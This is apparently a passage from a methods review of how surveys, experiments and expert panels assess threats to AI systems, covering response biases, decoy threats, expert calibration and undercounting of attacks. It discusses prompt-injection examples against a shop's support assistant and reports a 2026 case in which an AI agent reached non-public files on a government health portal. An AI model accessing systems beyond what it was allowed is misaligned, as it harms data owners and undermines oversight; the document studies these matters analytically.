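The simplest way to test a framework's completeness is to ask practitioners for threats before showing them any. A researcher could ask the online shop's engineers to list every way they can think of to misuse the support assistant, and then check whether each answer fits a category in the framework. An answer that fits no category reveals a gap. If an engineer doesn't mention a threat, that is only weak evidence that the threat is unrealistic, because people forget things they would recognise on a list.

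Open answers also take a long time to analyse, and sorting them can introduce more confirmation bias. A framework's author may force an answer such as "someone could trick it through the parcel tracking page" into an existing category to avoid admitting a gap. People who didn't write the framework should therefore sort the answers, which adds to the cost.

Researchers can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, by giving half the respondents the statement "this threat is realistic" and the other half "this threat is unrealistic". Suppose 80% of the first half and 40% of the second agree. The total is 120%, and if acquiescence explains the whole excess, 20% of respondents would agree with whichever statement they were given. Excluding them, 60 of the remaining 80 in every hundred, or 75%, consider the threat realistic. However, each version gets only half the sample.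 With 271 respondents, the margin of error for each half would be about eight percentage points instead of six, and a panel of seven would be far too small to split.

Forced-choice questions work with smaller groups. The shop's engineer could choose between "a stranger's email could make our assistant reveal another customer's address" and "something in our system would prevent this". The engineer then can't simply agree with a statement, and the researcher can ask anyone who chooses the second answer what would prevent the leak. The form also needs a "don't know" option so that engineers who have never checked don't have to guess.

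Distractor questions hide the purpose of a survey among unrelated items. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, used them to find out whether developers would let an AI agent edit configuration files, which control how software runs. To reduce confirmation bias, they mixed six questions about such files with seven about ordinary tasks such as completing code or fixing errors. All 13 asked whether the respondent would let an agent help. For the task of setting up a programming environment from a project's instructions, 80% of respondents were highly willing or had already done it. (The paper gives the number of respondents as 124 in one place and 112 in another.)

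The distractors made it harder to guess which answers mattered, but they more than doubled the number of questions. They also couldn't identify respondents who said yes to everything, because a developer could sensibly accept help with every task listed. Liu and colleagues removed the distractor answers before reporting the results, but could have published them as a comparison, since 80% willingness would mean less if willingness was just as high for every ordinary task. Including an invented threat that respondents should reject would test more directly for indiscriminate agreement.

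Demand effects are weaker if respondents don't know whose framework they are judging. In their slides, Dell and colleagues advise researchers to dissociate themselves from any particular design, to reduce differences in status between themselves and participants, and to check the results against other kinds of data. Researchers testing their own framework could hire an outside interviewer, or ask experts to compare it with a rival framework without saying who wrote either. An outside interviewer costs money and may know too little about security to ask good follow-up questions. Hiding authorship may not work in a small field, because experts may recognise a framework they have seen at a conference.

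A panel could also give one member the job of finding faults. *ThreatForest* does this with language models. After three models with different instructions score the threats, a fourth checks the scores. It may only lower a score, and only if it identifies a concrete defect. A human critic with the same rule would not have to worry about seeming rude, and having to name a specific defect would discourage vague objections. The critic may still exaggerate minor faults, so someone else has to decide which objections are sound, as human experts do in *ThreatForest*.

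Before a survey, authors could with little effort publish a rule for what counts as failure. For example, they could commit to no longer calling their framework complete if any expert names a workable attack that fits no category. For some of its ratings, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match it exactly. A threshold like this makes it harder to describe every result as a success, but it tests agreement, not accuracy. Authors could also choose a rule so lenient that their framework is sure to pass.

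None of these remedies makes experts independent if they all learned from the same list. A researcher can at least ask each expert what their answer is based on, such as a test, an incident at work or something they read. Suppose three of ten experts have checked the framework against systems they run, and the other seven are repeating one published list. Those seven count as one endorsement, so the ten together have the weight of four. A reader who began at 50% should then be about 73% confident that the framework is accurate, not the 92.5% that ten independent endorsements would support.

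## Whether practitioners can tell realistic threats from unrealistic ones

Researchers can measure how often people endorse false threats by mixing them with real ones and counting how many of each kind respondents accept. The 139-practitioner survey included one decoy, an invented threat that respondents should reject.

### The decoy in the 139-practitioner survey

Grosse and colleagues described five real attacks and the decoy, and asked respondents how relevant each was to their work. In the decoy, an attacker alters training data "to delete an untrained model". In the next sentence of the description, a pattern in the data deletes the model after training, which contradicts the claim that the model is untrained.

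Respondents could choose one of four ratings, from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or say that they didn't know or didn't understand. The researchers later compared the 40 people who had taken a lecture or course on attacks against machine learning with the 99 who had not:

| Threat | Average score, all 139 | With a course | Without a course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 2.88 | 2.17 | 0.71 |
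| Evasion | 1.99 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | 2.38 | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 2.40 | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 2.35 | 1.44 | 0.91 |
| Decoy | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The decoy scored significantly lower than every real attack, though some respondents reported high concern about it. All respondents saw the threats in the same order, with the decoy fourth, and the two attacks after it scored much higher, so tiredness doesn't explain the decoy's low score.

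However, a low average score doesn't always mean that respondents rejected the decoy, because the averages include numbers assigned to people who gave no rating. The decoy's scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.85. Ratings on a four-point scale can't have a standard deviation much above 1.5, so some of the numbers must lie outside the scale. Some of the people who brought the average down had probably said they didn't know or didn't understand. Those are sensible answers to a contradictory description, but they don't show that the respondents recognised a false threat.

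Some of the worried respondents may have been right, because it is hard to write a decoy that is certain to be false. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a computer loads the file. An attacker could delete a model by putting a harmful command in such a file.

### Discernment or familiarity

Respondents who had taken a course were significantly more concerned about all five real attacks, but not about the decoy. One explanation is that courses help people tell realistic threats from unrealistic ones. For example, the data scientist who believed that an attacker had to break into his company's systems before attempting evasion would have worried more if a course had corrected him.

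Another explanation is that courses teach people which attacks to worry about. Poisoning, evasion and model stealing are standard topics, while no course covers the decoy. The questionnaire did not name the attacks, but anyone who had taken a course could have recognised them from the descriptions.

The difference between the decoy and the real attacks may also be smaller than it looks. Respondents with a course scored the decoy 0.37 points higher than those without one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.1, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. That interval includes 0.88, the average difference for the five real attacks, so the survey was too small to rule out that knowledge raised concern about the decoy just as much.

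Being more concerned about a real attack doesn't always mean judging the threat more accurately. Fourteen respondents dismissed poisoning because outsiders could not reach their data. If they were right, a course should not have changed their minds. Grosse and colleagues did not check ratings against the access that each system allowed, so it is unclear whether the greater concern among respondents who had taken a course was justified. They also point out that people may have taken a course because they were already worried.

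A survey could separate the two explanations by including other kinds of threat:

| Threat | If courses improve discernment, people who took one are | If courses only create familiarity, people who took one are |
|---|---|---|
| Real and commonly taught | More concerned | More concerned |
| Real but rarely taught | More concerned | No more concerned |
| False and unlike anything taught | No more concerned | No more concerned |
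| False but similar to something taught | Less concerned | More concerned |

Grosse and colleagues asked about commonly taught attacks and a decoy unlike any of them. The two explanations predict the same results for all of these.

A false threat that resembles a real one would also be a harder test. Suppose the online shop rents its assistant's model from a supplier and nobody trains the model on customers' emails. A questionnaire might include the threat that a customer could poison the model by sending the same false complaint hundreds of times. The emails couldn't poison this model, but an engineer could easily accept the threat because poisoning is real and chatbots such as Tay have learned from conversations. To reject it, she would need to know how the shop's model learns, whereas she could reject the survey's decoy just by noticing that the description made no sense.

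### Experiments with known answers

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a planned experiment on how well people separate real threats from bogus ones and what helps them do it. The paper was published before the main experiment and includes results from a pilot with 41 master's students.

After four and a half hours of training, the students read about two common tasks: updating code on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Each task came with five real threats and five bogus ones, and students had to select the realistic ones and justify each choice. One group also received a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves between the parts of a system. A second group had to ask the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo for advice, a third had both kinds of help, and a fourth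 had neither.

| Help | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 1.1 |

The likelihood ratio is the average number of real threats accepted divided by the average number of bogus threats accepted. A reader who gave a threat a 50% chance of being real should raise that to about 70% if a student without help accepted it, but only to 52% if the student had both kinds of help, because those students accepted almost every threat, real or bogus.

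Students who used only the language model accepted more bogus threats than students without help, but they missed very few real ones. A rejection from one of them therefore lowers a reader's probability that a threat is real from 50% to about 10%, while a rejection from a student without help lowers it to 27%.

These figures are rough because each group had only about ten students. All 21 students with access to the language model followed the first advice it gave, and only two had practical security experience. GPT-3.5 is also years out of date, and a newer model might give better advice, but people who follow its first answer will still repeat its mistakes.

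The differences between the groups may have been due to chance. Mbaka's (2025) slides on her doctoral research, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, summarise what appears to be the full experiment. People with one kind of help did no better than those with none, and people with both kinds did no better than those with one. The slides give no rates of false acceptance.

In a related experiment, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues gave 98 students in two countries a mixture of real and fabricated threats (*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, 2025). The students considered data flow diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of events in a system. But when they had both, the data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats. Practitioners who say a framework is useful could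 similarly misjudge how much it helps them.

The correct answers in such experiments are sometimes open to dispute. In one of Mbaka and Tuma's bogus threats, an attacker with no account or privileges adds code to a GitHub project. The researchers considered it bogus because the project's owner can set rules to block such changes, but a student might reasonably wonder whether the owner has set them. GitHub doesn't let strangers write to a project even without those rules, so the threat is false for a different reason. Two researchers wrote the threats and two colleagues checked them, so the answer key also depends on expert judgement.

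*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* proposes a firmer standard than experts' reference answers, which it notes can contain omissions and disagreements. It tests threat-modelling tools on applications with a known set of deliberate vulnerabilities. Researchers could test people the same way, by asking them which threats would work against an application whose flaws the researchers already know.

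### Practitioners' ratings beside what the methods found

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* also reports which threats each of its three methods found, so readers can compare them with the practitioners' ratings. The researchers applied the methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, then sorted the results into the nine categories of OWASP's LLM list that applied to the system. ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four categories. The third method, a framework for AI sold as a service, covered three and missed prompt injection.

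Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven qualities, such as whether they had found important threats. The ratings partly agreed with the findings. ThreatFinderAI, which had joint-best coverage, received the highest average on every quality. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system, and none had found excessive agency or misinformation. But the team had read the comparison with OWASP's categories before rating the methods, so this agreement is weak evidence that they could have judged the coverage themselves.

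The team's ratings didn't match the findings in one respect. The team rated the AI-as-a-service framework above ADMIn both for finding important threats and for finding ones they would otherwise have missed. But of these two, only ADMIn had found prompt injection, which one member called "a real eye-opener" and which was among the threats the team valued most.

The researchers suggest that ADMIn was at a disadvantage because one of its three parts covers attacks on models, and the company doesn't build its own models. The AI-as-a-service framework also described its threats in more detail. Detail makes a threat easier to understand and fix, but may also make an incomplete list more convincing.

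The comparison can't show whether either list was accurate, because the researchers did not try the attacks on the system. They measured only coverage of OWASP's list, which is itself based largely on practitioners' votes.

### When experience makes judgement reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to agree on when to trust experts' intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, whereas Klein was known for his studies of skilled professionals such as firefighters. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough to predict, and that the expert must have had an opportunity to learn its regularities.

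A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players often lose a hand, but they win more over time and can learn which decisions tend to work. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people also need immediate and accurate feedback to learn from experience. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the environment is regular or that the expert has had such feedback.

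Some people in AI security come close to meeting both conditions. A red-team member who tests AI assistants every day by sending them hostile emails sees within seconds whether each email worked. She can learn which kinds of wording succeed and which permissions make an attack dangerous, though she has to relearn some of this whenever a developer changes the model.

The engineer who runs the shop's assistant learns much less from her job. If an attack succeeds without leaving a trace, she notices nothing unusual. If she installs a filter against a threat that was never real, no attack follows, and she may conclude that the filter works. She could believe in the threat for years because nothing in her work would contradict it. This lack of feedback may be one reason practitioners accept false threats.

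It is hard for anyone to learn how common attacks are. Attackers choose whatever is profitable and change their methods when defences improve, so last year's pattern may not hold this year. Most companies also see few attacks they can confidently identify.

When a practitioner calls an attack realistic, whether they have tried it and seen the result is a better guide to the value of that judgment than their years of experience.

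### Severity scores and observed attacks

Security experts have already faced a similar test with ordinary software vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Specialists designed its formula, which combines answers to questions such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage she could do. Many organisations have used the scores to decide what to fix first.

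In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared CVSS scores with records of attacks. They found that fixing a vulnerability just because it had a high score was no better than picking vulnerabilities to fix at random.

FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS uses a statistical model, trained on observed attacks, to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two systems on about 139,000 vulnerabilities in October 2023, when it observed attacks on 2.8% of them:

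| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all vulnerabilities chosen | Share of exploited vulnerabilities caught | Share of those chosen that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The CVSS rule caught more of the exploited vulnerabilities, but only by selecting more than half of all vulnerabilities. CVSS gave high scores to 82% of the exploited vulnerabilities and about 57% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. By this measure, the scores did better than chance but were still weak evidence that an attack would happen.

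CVSS was designed to measure how bad an attack would be, not how likely. The mistake was to use it as a forecast. Readers of a threat survey make the same mistake if they conclude that an attack is common when respondents ticked "relevant" because it would be serious.

The data behind EPSS omit attacks that sensors don't detect, but they still include thousands of exploited vulnerabilities, while ATLAS has only 57 case studies. Until someone collects far more data on AI attacks, researchers will have to rely partly on experts' estimates.

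### Cooke's method for weighting experts

Researchers can make better use of experts' estimates if they first measure how good each expert is at estimating. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method for this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and analysts have since used it for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

Each expert answers the questions that interest the researcher and some seed questions, whose answers the researcher knows but the experts don't. For every question, the expert should give a low figure that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the truth, a middle figure with a 50% chance, and a high figure with a 95% chance.

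A seed question might be how many of 100 hostile emails made a certain test assistant reveal a customer's address. Suppose an expert called Ana answers 10, 30 and 70, and another called Ben answers 25, 40 and 55. The researcher asks ten such questions and counts where the true answers fall:

| Position of the true answer | Expected | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
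| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the high figure | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Ben is overconfident, because four of the ten answers fell outside a range that should miss only one in ten. Cooke measures the mismatch with this formula:

mismatch = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers in each row, and p is the expected share. The sum runs over the four rows. Ana's mismatch is about 0.9 and Ben's is about 6.2. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. A chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom gives 0.83 for Ana and 0.10 for Ben.

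An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. Cooke therefore also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ranges:

information = Σ p ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of all possible answers that falls in each row. Ana's figures of 10, 30 and 70 divide the range from 0 to 100 into shares of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, which gives a score of 0.29. Ben's narrower figures give 0.80. The method averages this score over all the questions, but for simplicity we can treat these two scores as the averages.

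An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Ana's weight is 0.24 and Ben's is 0.08, so she gets 75% of the total weight and he gets 25%. Suppose the researcher asks how likely it is that attackers have tried the email attack on more than a fifth of online shops. If Ana says 10% and Ben says 50%, the simple average is 30%, but the weighted average is 20%.

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. If seven of Ben's ten ranges had missed, with four answers too low and three too high, his calibration score would have been about 0.0001, too low for narrow ranges to make up for.

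Cooke's weights have a reasonable record. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies, calculating weights from some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. In 26 of the studies, weighted answers scored higher than simple averages on a measure that combines calibration and information. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, although the simple averages were better calibrated.

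A researcher running a yes-or-no survey about threats could describe a test application and ask respondents about ten attacks that work on it and ten that don't. A respondent who says yes to eight of the working attacks and two of the others has a likelihood ratio of 4, so her endorsements should count for much more than those of someone who says yes to nine of each, whose ratio is 1.

Good seed questions about AI security are hard to find. Experts may remember published test results or look them up, so researchers have to run new tests and repeat them as models change. Such tests suit claims about whether an attack would succeed, but an expert who can predict how often an attack works may not know how often anyone tries it. For claims about prevalence, researchers could ask experts to predict how many attacks an incident database will record next month. Experts can't look up that answer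 in advance, but the database will count only reported attacks, and that count may be very different from the number that took place.

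## Why respondents' reports of attacks miscount them

Practitioners who can't predict attacks may still be able to report past ones. In the 139-practitioner survey, Grosse and colleagues asked, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes. The respondents' own descriptions support a much lower rate of attacks than one AI project in six.

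### From 24 reports to five attacks

The researchers asked everyone who said yes to describe their most severe case, and then sorted the descriptions:

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the four other security problems were thefts of computing power, at least one of them by cryptocurrency miners. In the third, an attacker intercepted traffic between two workflows, and the fourth involved a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Grosse and colleagues assumed that the six data breaches were unrelated to machine learning but could not be sure. The nine unclear replies were blank or contained phrases like "no details" and "brute force attacks".

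Even the five attacks on machine learning are doubtful. Two respondents described self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused this intentionally. A third described people spamming a recruitment system to improve their job search. A fourth wrote vaguely about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The fifth gave the most detailed report. Workers hired by a partner company to label training data felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the labelling, which harmed the models.

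Excluding the two vehicle cases leaves three respondents, or 2.2% of the sample. At the other extreme, if all the data breaches and unclear replies were attacks on machine learning, the total would be 20, or 14.4%. The descriptions are therefore compatible with almost any figure between 2% and 14%, but not with 17.3%.

Respondents did not describe most of the events they reported. Eight had experienced more than four circumventions, and the other 16 had experienced between one and four. Together they reported at least 70 events and described at most 24. An engineer whose worst experience was a cryptocurrency miner may also have had a poisoned model that she never mentioned.

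Respondents mentioned a few incidents in answers to other questions. One respondent, explaining why membership inference was relevant, wrote that users tried different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they had learned so that others could get past them. This is preparation for evasion rather than membership inference. Another respondent described something like poisoning but attributed it to a badly configured filter. It is unclear from the paper whether either respondent was among the 24.

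The word "circumvention" probably caused much of the confusion. It doesn't imply an attacker, and the question came before the questionnaire described any attacks, so respondents had to decide for themselves what counted. A cryptocurrency miner who takes over the servers that train a model disrupts an "AI based workflow", so the respondent who reported one may have answered correctly. But it would be a mistake to read 17.3% as the rate of attacks on models.

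The percentage also includes many projects that attackers had little chance to hit, since 56 of the 139 respondents were only starting to develop models or getting them into production. The question had no time limit, so the result is not a yearly rate, and a respondent with five years of live systems counted the same as one with a new prototype. Grosse and colleagues point out that their figure does not account for systems deployed in ways that make an attack virtually impossible.

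### The arithmetic of missed attacks and false reports

Survey respondents can make two kinds of error about attacks. They can miss an attack that nobody noticed, or they can report an event that was not an attack. Sensitivity is the share of attacked firms that report an attack, and specificity is the share of other firms that correctly report none. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The share of firms that report an attack is then:

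reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have hit 2% of firms. Of the attacked firms, 40% know about it and say so, while 5% of the others report something that wasn't an attack. Among 1,000 firms, the result is:

| | Firms | Firms that report an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 20 | 8 |
| Not attacked | 980 | 49 |
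| Total | 1,000 | 57 |

Of the 57 reports of attacks, 49 (86%) are false. The survey therefore gives an attack rate of 5.7%, almost three times the true rate, even though most of the attacked firms reported no attack.

A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

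true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.057 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.35 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the researcher assumed 4% instead of 5%, she would estimate a true rate of 4.7%, and if she assumed 6%, she would get a negative number. Dividing by 0.35 also makes the margin of error almost three times as large. With 139 respondents, the margin around a reported rate of 5.7% is about four percentage points before the correction and about 11 after it. She couldn't distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 10% with a survey of that size.

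The invented false-positive rate of 5% is close to what the 139-practitioner survey suggests for attacks on machine learning. Of the 134 respondents who did not describe an attack on machine learning, four (3%) described ordinary security problems. If the six data breaches were also unrelated to machine learning, the false-positive rate was at least 7.5%.

### Why surveys of rare crimes tend to overcount

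Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that surveys of rare crimes are likely to overestimate them. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported victims may have invented their attacks. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because the number of liars would grow in proportion.

False reports can be honest mistakes. Florêncio and Herley note that vague categories encourage people to include experiences that the researchers did not mean to count, such as reporting a dispute with an online shop as "online fraud". One respondent to an American government survey of identity theft tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. The cryptocurrency miners in the 139-practitioner survey are a milder example.

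Most of Florêncio and Herley's paper is about financial losses, where the errors are larger. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the estimated loss for a population of 200 million. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from a survey of about 5,000 people. Including them would have raised its estimate by $37.3 billion, roughly tripling it. Respondents can't report a loss below zero but can exaggerate without limit, so the errors don't cancel out.

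This argument applies only partly to attack rates, because each "yes" counts once, however exaggerated the report behind it is. It does apply to the number of attacks, where one respondent who claims 1,000 would outweigh everyone else in the survey. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by making "more than four" the highest answer, but this also means that nobody can calculate the total.

Yes-or-no questions produce an upward error because many more respondents could report an attack falsely than could miss one. In the example, 980 firms had not been attacked and only 20 had. The attacked firms were 12 times as likely to answer wrongly (60% against 5%), but false reports still outnumbered missed attacks by 49 to 12.

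Surveys of rare crimes also contain very few real cases. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a survey of 4,000 people by the research company Javelin included only about three victims of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. The survey of 139 practitioners includes five attacks on machine learning, so reclassifying one description would change the rate by a fifth.

Other evidence supports the claim that such surveys overcount. A 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner gave a victimisation rate about ten times as high as three estimates that did not rely on surveys, including one by Florêncio and Herley. They attribute the gap to selection bias, since victims may have been more willing to respond, but false reports would also have raised the rate.

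Florêncio and Herley's conclusion that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the findings of cyber-crime surveys is too strong for a simple attack rate, because a survey can still put a useful upper limit on it. False reports can only add to the total, so the true rate can't be higher than the reported rate divided by the sensitivity (the share of attacked firms that report an attack). If 5.7% of firms report an attack and at least 40% of attacked firms would have reported it, then no more than about 14% of firms have suffered one. The researcher can calculate this limit only if she knows something about how many attacks firms miss.

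### When missed attacks outweigh false reports

Someone who loses money to identity theft will usually notice eventually, but many attacks on AI systems leave nothing missing. A thief who copies a model by querying it leaves the original running, and the queries may look like a customer's. None of the five respondents who described attacks on machine learning mentioned model stealing or membership inference. Perhaps nobody had tried these attacks on their systems, or perhaps nobody had noticed them.

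Secrecy also lowers the count. A respondent who knows about an attack may have signed an agreement not to discuss it, or may worry that the researcher will identify the company. The person who wrote "no details" may have been in this position, or may have been in a hurry. In the formula, an attack that a firm hides reduces the sensitivity in the same way as one it never noticed.

False reports and missed attacks cancel out at one particular true rate:

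break-even rate = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed)

With the figures from the example, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 7.7%. If the true rate is lower than this, the survey overstates it, and if it is higher, the survey understates it:

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.2% | 96% |
| 2% | 5.7% | 86% |
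| 7.7% | 7.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 12% | 33% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 11% |

When attacks are rare, even a large relative change in their true rate barely changes the reported rate. If the true rate quadrupled from 0.5% to 2%, the survey would show an increase of only half a percentage point, which most readers would dismiss as noise.

Whether a survey overcounts or undercounts attacks may therefore depend on how it defines an attack. Strangers might try to trick the online shop's assistant every week, and if most shops were targeted as often but didn't check their logs, a survey of attempts would greatly undercount them. Successful thefts of customers' addresses are probably much rarer, and a survey could easily overcount them because some respondents would mistake an ordinary fault, such as the assistant sending a reply to the wrong customer, for a theft.

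### How little is known about detection

To correct a survey for missed attacks, a researcher needs to know how often practitioners notice attacks. In their survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to estimate their probability of noticing an attack on their AI-based workflows, from 1 (very low) to 100 (very high), but discarded the question as uninformative.

Grosse and colleagues describe the discarded answers as a bell curve with quartiles around 25 and 75. A true bell curve with those quartiles would put nearly a fifth of the answers outside the scale, so the answers must have been spread more evenly. Numbers picked at random would have about the same quartiles.

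The answers may have varied because some companies are much better at noticing attacks than others. But respondents had no good way to know what share of attacks they noticed. An engineer who noticed three last year, for example, doesn't know how many she missed.

A company can measure its sensitivity by attacking itself. Suppose the shop's red team makes 20 attacks on the assistant without warning the engineers, who notice eight. That gives an estimate of 40%, but with only 20 attacks, the true figure could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If the researcher used these limits to correct the reported rate of 5.7%, still assuming 5% false positives, the true rate would be between 1.2% and 5%. The red team's attacks would also have to resemble those of real intruders, because a company that notices clumsy attacks may miss careful ones.

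Differences in detection can also mislead researchers who compare companies. In the 139-practitioner survey, respondents who reported more circumventions tended to work for organisations with more security measures. The list of measures included security testing and incident response, which help a company notice attacks, so the correlation may reflect better detection rather than attacks prompting companies to protect themselves. A company without such measures could report no attacks for years because nobody was looking.

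In the 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues repeated the earlier questions about circumventions, but their paper doesn't report the answers, so readers can't tell whether the rate changed.

### A breach that nobody knew about for weeks

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the agent was researching public medical spending, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

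Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. After a review of billions of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The agency's security staff saw the email the next day, 84 days after the breach, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

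If a researcher had surveyed both organisations in July, even honest and well-informed respondents could not have reported the breach. In late August, some people at OpenAI could have reported it, but nobody at Services Australia could. The agency learned of it only because OpenAI sent an email, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

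News of a breach also spreads slowly inside an organisation. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. A data scientist in another part of the agency, the kind of person who answers surveys about AI, might have heard even later.

By October the breach was public, but the wording of the question would still have affected the count, and the same event could have produced two reports or none. Someone at Services Australia could truthfully say that nobody had circumvented the agency's AI, because the agent had broken into a website. Someone at OpenAI might say yes, because the agent had bypassed its restrictions, or no, because no outsider had attacked the agent.

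Delays in discovering attacks matter most when a survey asks about a recent period. Suppose that attacks occur evenly through the year and that every firm discovers them after 84 days. A survey about the past 12 months would miss all the attacks from the last 84 days, or 23% of the total. A repeat survey a year later that also covered only the previous 12 months wouldn't recover them, because many would be too old to count. An attack that took more than a year to discover would never appear in such a survey.

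### Incident percentages from industry and government

Companies and governments also publish percentages of organisations that have suffered attacks, and readers often compare these figures although they count different things. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 13% of organisations had experienced breaches of AI models or applications, and another 8% did not know whether they had. But all 600 organisations studied had suffered a data breach, so the 13% is not a share of organisations in general. If, for example, a fifth of all organisations had a data breach that year, and IBM's sample was typical of them, 2.6% of all organisations would have had a breach involving AI.

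The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* sampled businesses at random, so its percentages describe businesses in general. It found that 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. That definition is broad because it includes failed attempts, and 85% of the affected businesses had received phishing messages or something similar. A business could therefore count as attacked because an employee received a fake invoice and deleted it. The survey also found that 20% of businesses had been victims of cyber crime, a narrower category based on the criminal law.

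We can't tell from IBM's 13% and the government's 43% whether attacks on AI are rarer than other attacks, because IBM counted breaches at organisations that had already been breached, while the government counted attempts at all kinds of businesses. The 43% and 20% figures differ only because they use different definitions, since both cover the same businesses in the same year.

Researchers studying AI could follow the British survey by naming specific events instead of asking about attacks in general, and by asking only about the past 12 months. The survey warns that businesses can report only the breaches they have identified, so the true figures may be higher.

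A questionnaire for the online shop could ask whether, in the past 12 months, anyone outside the company had sent the assistant instructions meant to make it misbehave, and whether the assistant had followed them. It could then ask the engineer how the shop found out, when the attack happened, and what evidence there was that it was deliberate. If she answers that the assistant once gave a customer the wrong address and she doesn't know why, the researcher can record a fault rather than an attack.

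## Recorded attacks compared with the threats practitioners fear

Researchers can sometimes count attacks without surveying practitioners. Some attacks are instructions to language models written into web pages and documents, and in 2026 several teams searched for these on a large scale. Their counts, along with databases of reported incidents, can be compared with the threats practitioners said they feared.

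### What practitioners feared in 2020 and 2021

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in the United States or Europe. At each, they spoke to a developer who built models and to someone responsible for security. They asked which of 11 attacks would affect the organisation most. Poisoning got 10 votes, model stealing six, and backdoors and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) four each. Membership inference got three, evasion two, and the other five attacks none. The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack.

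The question was about damage, so the ranking doesn't show which attacks the organisations thought likely. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which one financial company mentioned by name. Few respondents could have drawn on attacks against their own systems, because only five organisations had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning and most security engineers had no means of detecting them. One security analyst worried more about malware and targeted phishing, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

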